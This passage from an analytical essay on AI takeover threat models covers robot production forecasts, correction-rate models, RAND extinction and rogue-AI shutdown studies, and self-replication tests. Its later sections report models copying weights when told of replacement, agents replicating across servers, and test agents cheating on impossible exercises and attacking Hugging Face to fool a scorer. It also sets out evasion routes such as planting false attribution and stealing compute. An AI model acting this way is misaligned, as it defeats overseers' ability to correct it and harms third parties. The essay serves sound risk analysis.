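Cotra asked whether millions of robots might eventually need only thousands of people. Lee didn't think so, because of jobs like logging, climbing telephone poles and pulling fibre-optic cable through crawl spaces. The number of people matters because an AI would struggle to coerce ten million people in secret, but it might find a thousand who would help willingly or under threat. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of AI production, count the people in it and track how the number falls. Neither she nor Lee knew of such a count.

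### How many robots there are

Factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Denain and Rivière's Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same figure. Estimates for 2026 differ more.

| Source of the count | Period in 2026 | Humanoid robots |
|---|---|---|
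| Smart Analytics Global | January to June | 19,100 shipped |
| Counterpoint Research | January to June | over 22,000 shipped |
| Counterpoint Research | January to September | over 38,000 shipped |
| Counterpoint Research | Full year | over 50,000 forecast |
| Smart Analytics Global | Full year | 60,000 forecast |
| Chinese expectation | Full year | over 100,000 made |

The Counterpoint figures come from Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), except those for the nine months, which come from Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The Smart Analytics Global numbers come from TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), which also gives a projection of 500,000 robots a year by 2030. The Chinese expectation comes from *PrimeBOT’s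 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, an article in the state-run Global Times, and is well above either research firm's prediction.

Growth from 16,000 to 50,000 robots in a year means output doubles about every seven months. But most of these robots do not replace workers. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and producing training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, or about 4,000 robots together. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70%, but commercial uses may include robots rented out to dance at events.

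Toyota plans to add 400,000 robots to its factories from 2028. According to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026), most would be conventional industrial machines, many of which would replace older equipment. Vedomosti reported the figure as 400,000 humanoids, which shows how easily people overestimate the number of humanoids. The plan is closer to Lee's picture of specialised machines working alongside people than to a factory staffed by humanoids.

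### From 50,000 robots to 100 million

If a quantity doubles at a steady pace, its size after a time *t* is

N = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

where N₀ is the starting number and *d* is the doubling time. To find how long growth takes, we count the doublings. Going from 50,000 robots to 100 million is a 2,000-fold increase, and since 2¹¹ is 2,048, that takes about 11 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time from 50,000 to 100 million |
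|---|---|
| 1 year | 11 years |
| 6 months | 5 years 6 months |
| 3 months | 2 years 9 months |

The starting number of robots has little effect on the timeline. If the Chinese expectation of 100,000 is right, reaching the same total takes one fewer doubling, which saves a year in the slowest case and three months in the fastest.

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion good robots. Growing from 50,000 robots to 100 million in that time implies a doubling time of roughly 11 to 22 months, which isn't especially slow. Most of his 50 years must therefore be spent waiting for a robot worth mass-producing. Cotra asked him whether it would be right to extrapolate a steady doubling once everyone agreed the robots' bodies were good enough. He accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production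 takes off, but said it is much harder to predict how long it takes to make a machine reliable.

Durability also affects the calculation. Suppose robot production doubles every year, but each robot lasts only a week. At any time, there would be about 1/75 as many working robots as if they never broke. Production would need a little over six more doublings to make up the difference, so the fleet would reach the same size about six years later. If robots were building the robots, such a short life would also slow the doubling.

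A three-month doubling time looks impossible with ordinary construction. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more elsewhere. If capacity doubled every three months and each factory took nine months, builders would always need seven times the world's existing capacity under construction.

Parts also limit how many robots can be built. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. Even if robot makers bought the world's entire supply of the scarcest types, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. But reducers are much easier to make than chips and don't require clean rooms, so Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if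 demand were strong enough.

In one scenario, robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. The forecast is that by the end of 2030, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Starting from 50,000 in 2026, production would double every six to ten months. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, so 100 million a year would take about 200. These estimates assume that people run the expansion without any help from the robots.

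### How fast an automated economy could grow

Growth could speed up once robots build robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Hadshar and Davidson (2025) describe three stages. At first, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, tiny machines could double in number in days or weeks, an estimate based partly on how fast living things reproduce. One reader objected that living things don't limit how fast engineered machines can reproduce, just as a cheetah's speed doesn't limit how fast vehicles can go. Another reader passed on a concern from David Manheim that the model underestimates how much AI direction could raise output if the best workers are many times better than the average one.

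Binder reaches a similar figure for robot factories by a different method. He uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate how fast the whole economy could grow if robots and chips did all the work. He finds that if owners reinvested everything the economy made, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If they reinvested only half, it would double every 20 months. Today's economy can't grow this fast because it can't manufacture the workers that new factories would need.

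The calculation doesn't assume any new science, which makes it more convincing than most forecasts of explosive growth. But it assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work and robots that can do the physical work, which is what Lee doubts. Yearly doubling also wouldn't start immediately. Binder expects the overall economy to take several years to double at first, because robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two more to double again. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a note on the Effective Altruism Forum that accompanies a podcast interview with Binder, grants that his analyses show such growth is possible but fairly objects that they reveal very little about how likely it is.

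### Solar panels that double in weeks

Electricity is the slowest part of an automated economy to copy if it comes from today's solar panels. A panel has to run for about a year to produce the energy used to make it. This *energy payback time* limits how fast panels alone could power the production of more panels. For example, if a panel took 100 megajoules to make and produced 10 megajoules a day, its payback time would be ten days. An economy that put all of its panels' output into making new panels could then grow by at most a tenth per day, and would need about seven days to double.

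Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026) designs a solar power system to make this time as short as possible. Ordinary panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for decades. Binder's panels only have to last a year, so they can be thin plastic films that robots unroll on the ground and staple down. Iron-air batteries supply power at night. They store energy by turning iron ore into metal and release it as the iron rusts.

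With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system takes about 10 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. Allowing for the factories that make it and for delays in processing materials and building plants, the power supply could double in 16 days at the fastest. Even if every link in the supply chain added 12 days of transport, the four designs considered could double in 10 days to a month.

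The design's panels use perovskite, a light-absorbing material that nobody yet manufactures at anything near the scale required, and engineers have tested one of its battery catalysts for only hundreds of hours. The design also assumes abundant robot labour. Known caesium reserves would run short at around 100 terawatts, but that is about 28 times the electricity the world generates today, and Binder thinks a design without caesium should be possible.

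The result is a limit on one sector, so it doesn't mean the whole economy would double in weeks. Binder calculates that an automated economy using 2017 methods and powered mostly by fossil fuels could double in about seven months. If energy were free, that would fall only to about five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He also thinks robots and chips may be harder to multiply than power. Still, his estimate seriously weakens the claim that an energy shortage would hold back an AI that already had capable robots.

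How long AI systems would need to develop a technology depends on how hard the technology is, as well as on how clever the systems are. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that almost nobody tries to estimate this time. People debate at length how clever AI systems will become, then assume that clever enough systems would have molecular machines or starships within a year or two. Epoch AI suggests choosing one technology, specifying the number of AI workers and their equipment, and then estimating how long they would need. The only public example it could think of was Binder's solar system estimate.

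Cotra's faster route to self-sufficiency, through tiny machines, therefore has no comparable engineering estimate to support it. That is a reason to doubt any confident claim about how long it would take, whether one year or 50.

### Why it might take much longer

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for a slow transition. It distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the slow work of getting people and organisations to change how they operate. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and ways of working around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous, such as in power plants.

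Binder replies that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains. Unlike an electric motor, a capable AI could help redesign the factory around itself. This is a good reply for office work, where companies can adopt AI without building anything. It is less convincing for mines and chip fabs, which need permits, machinery and years of construction.

He adds that a few years of slow adoption are negligible when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That's reasonable for a forecast of economic growth, but those years could greatly affect the chance of a takeover, because people might use them to discover that a system is misaligned.

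### When delay lowers the risk

Suppose people detect and correct a misaligned system at a steady rate *r* per year, and the system needs *T* years before it can do without them. The chance that they correct it in time is

P(correction) = 1 − e^(−rT)

If *r* is 0.2 and *T* is 5, this is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. It would be 18% with a one-year delay and 86% with a ten-year delay. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured *r*. If *r* were 0.02, a five-year delay would give people less than a 10% chance.

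The formula also covers only one system. If three developers each built a misaligned system, and people had to correct all three independently within five years, the chance of success would fall from 63% to about 25%. It would fall less if finding one flawed system helped people find the others.

How fast machines could replace human labour depends a lot on what the AI has to do in the meantime. In the comments on an article in his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee argued that an AI couldn't secretly build an army even with a trillion dollars. He wrote that local officials would want to meet the head of any company that asked to build a large factory, and that workers would guess what they were making and some would tell the government. On a deserted island, the AI would have to build ports and airports before the factories.

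This is a strong argument that people would catch an AI that built its own weapons industry, but it doesn't apply to an AI that waits for companies to build the robots. People could detect the waiting AI only through its behaviour or by examining the model itself, which may be much harder than noticing a weapons industry.

### Why people may become worse at correcting AI

The formula assumes that *r* stays the same, but automation could lower it. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes how this could happen, using three milestones for any industry. At *adequacy*, machines can just about keep the work going without people. At *parity*, removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the people. At *supremacy*, work would go faster without people. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years later, with chip and power production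 following.

With each milestone, a company loses more by switching off a suspicious AI system. Before adequacy it loses a useful tool, but after parity it loses more than it would by dismissing its entire staff, so its managers will want much stronger evidence before they act. They may also have fewer people who understand the work well enough to notice a problem, and may have to rely on other AI systems to check the work.

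*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, extends this worry from companies to whole societies. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces these, ordinary people lose the ability to resist by striking, refusing orders or taking their money elsewhere. Losing influence in one area can also cause people to lose it in another, for example when companies use their wealth from AI to influence the rules that govern it. Binder compares the result to states that live on oil money, whose rulers can ignore their citizens.

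Delay helps much less if the rate falls over time. Suppose, again as an illustration, that *r* starts at 0.2 but halves every two years as companies hand over more work to machines. The chance of correction within five years is then about 38%, compared with 63% if *r* stays at 0.2. A ten-year delay raises it to about 43%, and an unlimited delay to only about 44%, because people lose most of their ability to act in the first few years.

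The rate could also rise if people learn from early failures, build better tools for inspecting models, or use trustworthy AI systems to watch the others. Lee proposed preventing AI from controlling weapons and other key infrastructure. One of his readers replied that this would make the economy much less productive. Binder thinks such restraint would be hard to maintain, because any country that allowed full automation would become vastly richer than its neighbours within a few years.

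## Scenario studies of extinction and of shutting down a rogue AI

Whether people could stop a misaligned AI in time depends partly on what each side could do in a crisis. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, have studied whether an AI could kill everyone and whether people could shut down an AI that had already spread around the world.

In a scenario study, researchers work through a possible course of events and look for steps that would fail. Such a study can show that a path to some outcome is plausible and what an AI would need to follow it. It can't show how probable the outcome is, because nobody knows how many other paths exist or whether an AI would take any of them. Finding a path is also more informative than failing to find one, because a single workable plan would refute the claim that AI could never cause human extinction, while three unworkable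 plans would not prove it.

### RAND's three cases

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tested that claim in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report from May 2025. Vermeer, a physical scientist, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try. They also excluded any disaster that would leave survivors, including the collapse of civilisation.

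Nuclear war was the least likely of the three cases to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The report, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes, found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons.

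The team was less reassuring about engineered pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A pandemic would have to kill all but one person in two million to leave fewer than 4,000 survivors out of 8 billion people. Communities would also isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and an AI would have to reach them after the societies around them had collapsed. The team could not determine whether a pandemic was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out.

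The third case was deliberate warming of the planet. The team thought carbon dioxide alone would not cause extinction, because people could survive by moving, as far as the poles if necessary. But much more powerful greenhouse gases exist, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of the team's hypothesis. It also says an AI's role is unclear. Somebody would have to produce the gases on an industrial scale and hide this from international monitoring.

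Vermeer concludes that each scenario would be immensely hard to carry out and none could happen by accident, but that it isn't absurd to think AI could kill everyone.

Judging each case separately may make extinction look harder than it is. The report accepts that a capable attacker might combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. However, combining methods would also do more damage to the power plants and factories the AI needs.

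### What an AI would need

According to Vermeer, an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The dependence argument also holds that an AI would need to operate without people, but RAND's team reached this point by thinking about the last survivors. Someone or something would have to kill them after society had begun to collapse, and human helpers would be dying along with everyone else. In the pathogen case, the team writes that the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

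It is less clear that an AI would need the objective of causing extinction. The three cases are all deliberate attacks, so they unsurprisingly require intent. The finding that extinction could not happen by accident is convincing for those cases, but it doesn't extend to MIRI's scenario, in which an AI's industry overheats the Earth as a side effect.

Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people would give up AI's benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and funding research on AI safety. These measures would make extinction harder to cause, whether the attacker was an AI or a person.

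### An AI that is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that warns the public about threats to human survival, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that RAND's team left out the most important step. It says an AI would take control first and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. In a reply to a reader, the author adds that an AI in control would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

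Taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction does. The Observatory cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of 9 million to surrender, roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI might need even less force if it could use the media to manipulate what people believe, or use stolen money to pay them to work for it.

A good objection to using RAND's study as evidence against a takeover is that the team counted survivors, and a takeover can succeed with almost everyone alive. Taking control would also make several of the study's four requirements for extinction easier to meet. An AI that ruled the world would already command the physical systems and have much less need to hide. It could keep people working until it had enough robots to replace them.

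But even with enough time to cause extinction, an AI would need a reason to, and it would have to stay in control that long. If people had a 1% chance of overthrowing it each year, its chance of lasting a century would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its chance of lasting three centuries would be about 5%. These odds are only an illustration, since an AI would probably become harder to overthrow as it built more robots. Still, "unlimited time" assumes permanent control, which the example of Rotterdam doesn't support. The German occupation of the Netherlands lasted five years and ended because foreign armies defeated Germany. People under a worldwide takeover would have no foreign armies to rescue them, but an AI might lack the large number of loyal soldiers that the Germans had on the ground.

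The Observatory also objects that a superintelligence wouldn't be limited to the three methods RAND studied. That is true, so the study can't prove that AI is safe, but the objection doesn't show that an unknown method would work. When a reader of the reply asked for a concrete example, the author answered that an AI that controlled a population could turn some people against the rest, as governments have done in past genocides. This answer again assumes that the AI has already taken over.

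RAND's findings therefore apply mainly to a sudden attempt to kill everyone, which looks very hard for an AI that still needs people. They provide much less evidence about the chance of a takeover or how people would fare after one.

### Whether people could pull the plug

An AI's physical needs should also give people a way to fight back, by cutting off its electricity or its connections, but people need the same electricity and connections. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes catastrophes in which people could regain control at extreme cost from those in which they could not regain it at all. To prepare for the second kind, he recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that an AI has fewer things it can attack.

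*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic responses: an electromagnetic pulse, a global Internet shutdown, and specialised AI that fights the rogue system. A *rogue AI* is one that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Vermeer imagines one that has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He chose responses that might have a global effect and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice.

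These choices make the problem about as hard as it could be. Vermeer supposes that the AI might already be able to survive without human maintainers, though the need for them is the weakness that most limits today's systems. He also leaves out cutting power to individual data centres, because the effect is local, and attacking power plants or computing sites, because that would be hard to do worldwide. But an AI that still needed a few large data centres would be most vulnerable to those measures.

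### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. The standard estimate of its peak strength is 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long and destroy small components. But a building with metal walls and no windows would reduce the field inside tenfold, and many devices have some protection against voltage surges. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

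Covering a large area would also take a lot of weapons. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that 50 to 100 would be necessary to cover the mainland United States. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. Covering a tenth of it would take

(0.1 × 150 million) ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

They would also have to happen at intervals, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them.

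The pulse might do more harm to people than to the AI. It could wreck long power lines even if the computers inside shielded buildings survived, and people would then have to fight without electricity or telephones. An AI with protected robots or stored copies of itself might recover sooner than people did. Other nuclear powers would also see what looked like the start of a nuclear attack and might retaliate.

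A country could use far fewer weapons if it aimed only at data centres. But Vermeer points out that if it knew which data centres to target, it could probably cut their power instead. An electromagnetic pulse would therefore make sense only against an AI that was too widespread to switch off locally but still vulnerable to damaged electronics, and only if other nuclear powers trusted the country that launched it.

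### A global Internet shutdown

The purpose of shutting down the Internet would be to stop an AI from copying itself to new machines and its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three ways to shut the Internet down, and a government could combine them.

One option is to stop the systems that direct traffic between networks. If all the largest network companies stopped announcing their routes at the same time, almost the whole Internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic monitoring might reverse the change. The Internet is also made up of roughly 200,000 separately run networks, many of them small, and a capable AI might find other routes through the smaller ones.

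Another option is to disable the domain name system, which translates the names of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this might be the easier option politically. However, the root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and other computers store recent answers, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. After that, people would struggle to find anything online, but an AI could store the numerical addresses, so the shutdown would harm people more than the AI.

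The most thorough method is to physically disconnect the equipment. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most Internet traffic. Vermeer thinks a complete disconnection is impossible to achieve quickly enough to be useful, because traffic could still travel through satellites, private cables and connections within countries.

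A partial shutdown of the Internet would slow copying much more than communication. Sending a trillion-parameter model, which is about 8 trillion bits, takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second and more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. But existing copies of the AI could still coordinate with short text messages, which need almost no capacity.

Shutting down the Internet would do enormous harm to people, because banks, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces and the control systems of power and water companies all use it. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove every copy without the Internet.

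### AI that fights AI

Vermeer also considers two kinds of defensive software. *Digital vermin* would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A *hunter/killer AI* would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

He thinks defensive AI is more likely to work than a pulse or an Internet shutdown, but calls it highly speculative. Digital vermin would have to change themselves fast enough to keep ahead of a clever opponent. A built-in off switch would let people remove them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. A hunter/killer AI might need so much independence to win that people could not be sure of controlling it, and they would then face two dangerous systems.

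The defenders could openly use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines. Because a few companies hold most of the world's AI chips, the defenders might have hundreds of times as much computing power as an AI that had only recently escaped. This advantage would disappear if the rogue AI secretly controlled one of those companies' data centres, or if the defensive AI had the same flaw as the system it was fighting.

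Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to reliably stop an AI that has spread worldwide, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. His analysis shows only that one country probably couldn't shut down an AI alone and at short notice after it had spread everywhere. Several governments with a plan might be able to disconnect the main data centres in their own territories, which would cause much less damage than any of the global options.

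### An exercise with an unknown attacker

All of these responses assume that people know an AI is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which the participants didn't know this at first. They played members of a National Security Council committee that had to advise the president. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times from spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the rest were analysts.

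The exercise began with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks in other countries. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They didn't communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

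Participants wanted different responses depending on who they thought the attacker was. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was a terrorist group, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop it from spreading. The United States could hardly prepare for war with China while asking for its help.

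This gives a rogue AI an obvious way to protect itself, which is to plant evidence that a rival country was responsible. Governments might then spend the most important days preparing to fight each other. The participants had to wait only one imaginary week for a reliable answer. In a real crisis, the answer might take much longer or never come, and officials might not believe it if it did.

In every run, participants also doubted that the United States could shut down connected machines on a large scale. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable or which infrastructure to disconnect first. The government would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them foreign. Some participants suggested building physical switches into the machines, since an AI that controlled a machine's software might disable a software switch. One group pointed out that the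 AI would probably have compromised the telephone and computer networks that officials would use to organise a response.

Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once a rogue AI had spread as far as it did in the exercise. This is evidence that officials don't feel prepared, but not that an AI could spread so far, because RAND wrote that into the scenario. The AI in the exercise also revealed itself with a deadly attack, while one that waited quietly for companies to automate their factories would give officials no attack to investigate.

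Some precautions would help no matter who the attacker was. Participants suggested strengthening the defences of military systems and vital infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted backup systems and a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) likewise argue for working out emergency procedures before an AI escapes human control.

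Another RAND paper expresses optimism that engineers can design practical safeguards to protect American infrastructure even from a superintelligence. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that such safeguards would also work against a hostile state, or a company that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power. These defences are especially valuable because they can work before anyone identifies the attacker. But they would have to withstand attacks that their designers can't foresee, and a plan to build them is much weaker evidence that they would work than a successful test.

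### When a shutdown is worth the cost

Officials would probably have to decide on a shutdown before they were sure what was happening. Let *q* be the chance that a rogue AI is responsible and will take over if nobody stops it, and let *s* be the chance that the shutdown would stop it. If *L* is the harm from a takeover and *C* is the harm from the shutdown, then shutting down is worthwhile when

q × s × L > C

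Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a rogue AI is responsible and a 30% chance that shutting down the Internet would stop it. The shutdown would then reduce the chance of a takeover by three percentage points. It would be worthwhile only if a takeover were more than 33 times as harmful as the shutdown.

A drastic response to a suspected AI takeover can itself cause a catastrophe, so the risk of extinction doesn't by itself justify acting on a slight suspicion. If an electromagnetic pulse reduced the chance of a takeover by three percentage points but had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, it could easily do more harm than good. An Internet shutdown that failed to stop the AI could leave people less able to resist it. A false alarm would also make it harder for officials to get cooperation the next time.

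Disconnecting a single data centre is so much less disruptive than a wider shutdown that much weaker evidence could justify it. It is also most likely to work early on, while the AI is in only a few places. As the AI spreads, officials may become more confident that something is wrong, but by then they would have to shut down much more to stop it.

An AI's dependence on electricity and networks therefore protects people only if they can identify the attacker and cut it off without doing themselves intolerable harm. They could do both if an AI had escaped to a few rented servers and its developer noticed in time, but they would be unlikely to manage either if it was running on the computers that operate the hospitals, banks and power grid, and every government suspected another of the attack.

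## What tests and incidents show about AIs obtaining compute

RAND's studies assumed that a rogue AI had already spread around the world. Tests and incidents give some evidence of whether today's models could take over other people's computers and keep control of them. In July 2026, AI agents (models that use a computer to carry out tasks) broke into another company's systems within days, without buying any chips or electricity. But the agents still ran on their developer's chips, and the developer could shut them down once it realised what they were doing.

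### Tests of self-replication

To grow beyond its developer's control, an AI model would have to copy itself to other machines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a set of tests for the skills this requires, called RepliBench. It tests separately whether a model can obtain its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), get money or compute, install itself on a new machine, and stay there. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

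It is harder for a model to copy itself than to pass these tests, because it has to complete every step in a row. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). It could try again after a failure, but each failure might alert someone.

AISI measured these gains in controlled, simplified settings. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's caution that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggle to get and keep access to new computing resources. This assessment covers models released up to October 2025.

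AISI also found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. But in a 2024 experiment by Meinke and colleagues, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told that they would be replaced.

### A test of the whole process

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested all the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). In each run, they told a model to break into a second machine and set up a working copy of a model there. The second machine had one easily exploited security flaw and no additional defences.

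The Qwen models in the test copied their own weights, which anyone can download. Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers and couldn't copy their own weights, so they copied Qwen's instead.

| Model | Runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success when it didn't refuse | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
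| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 85 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 nine months after Opus 4, so this ability improved quickly. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, which lowers its overall rate a lot. Refusals offer less protection with open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to refuse less.

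In another test, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India, without human help. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and then the researchers ended the test. If every copy kept making new ones at that pace, there would be almost 17 million after 24 doublings, which would take less than a day. That is more than the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, so the copies would soon run out of chips.

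In practice they would run out much sooner, because they could use only badly defended machines with suitable chips. The researchers supplied all four machines, each with an AI chip that had 80 gigabytes of memory, and most servers that run websites have no comparable chip. The copies were also unreliable. In separate runs with Qwen3.5-122B, the first copy made another 9% of the time, and the next copy did so 6% of the time. At 6%, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to make one more, and it has to succeed before anybody notices and deletes it.

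A model that fits on one chip is also much less capable than the largest models, which need much rarer machines with many linked chips. But small models are improving too. One Qwen model with 35 billion parameters never completed a copy, while its successor of the same size succeeded 13% of the time. As models need less hardware to reach a given level of skill, the scarcity of chips slowly becomes less of a protection.

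### Buying compute or stealing it

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, analysed a threat it called *rogue replication*. METR asked whether AI agents that acquired resources and evaded shutdown could buy or earn enough compute to form a large population.

Suppose an AI rents H100s at $2 an hour each. Running one copy of a trillion-parameter model on 13 chips would then cost $26 an hour, or about $228,000 a year. If each copy earned $30 an hour, the AI could use the surplus to rent chips for more copies, but at $20 an hour it would run out of money. Renting a million H100s would cost about $17.5 billion a year, and an AI would struggle to earn that much without attracting attention.

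By 2026, models had become much better at breaking into machines, which makes stealing compute a more serious alternative to renting it. An AI that steals compute pays no rent, but the owner may notice and take the chips back. The number of unguarded chips, rather than the AI's income, then limits how much compute it can get.

AI companies now give self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once included it in the thresholds for requiring stronger safeguards but removed it in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a model's release. These decisions look harder to defend now that success rates have risen from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6.

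### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible.

The attackers were OpenAI's own models. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to test the models' hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

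OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on a hacking exercise. An estimated 30% to 40% of the exercises were impossible, and agents assigned one looked for ways to cheat. Roughly 1,200 agents found each other on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents had already worked out the answers to their exercises, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so they could have just handed in the answers.

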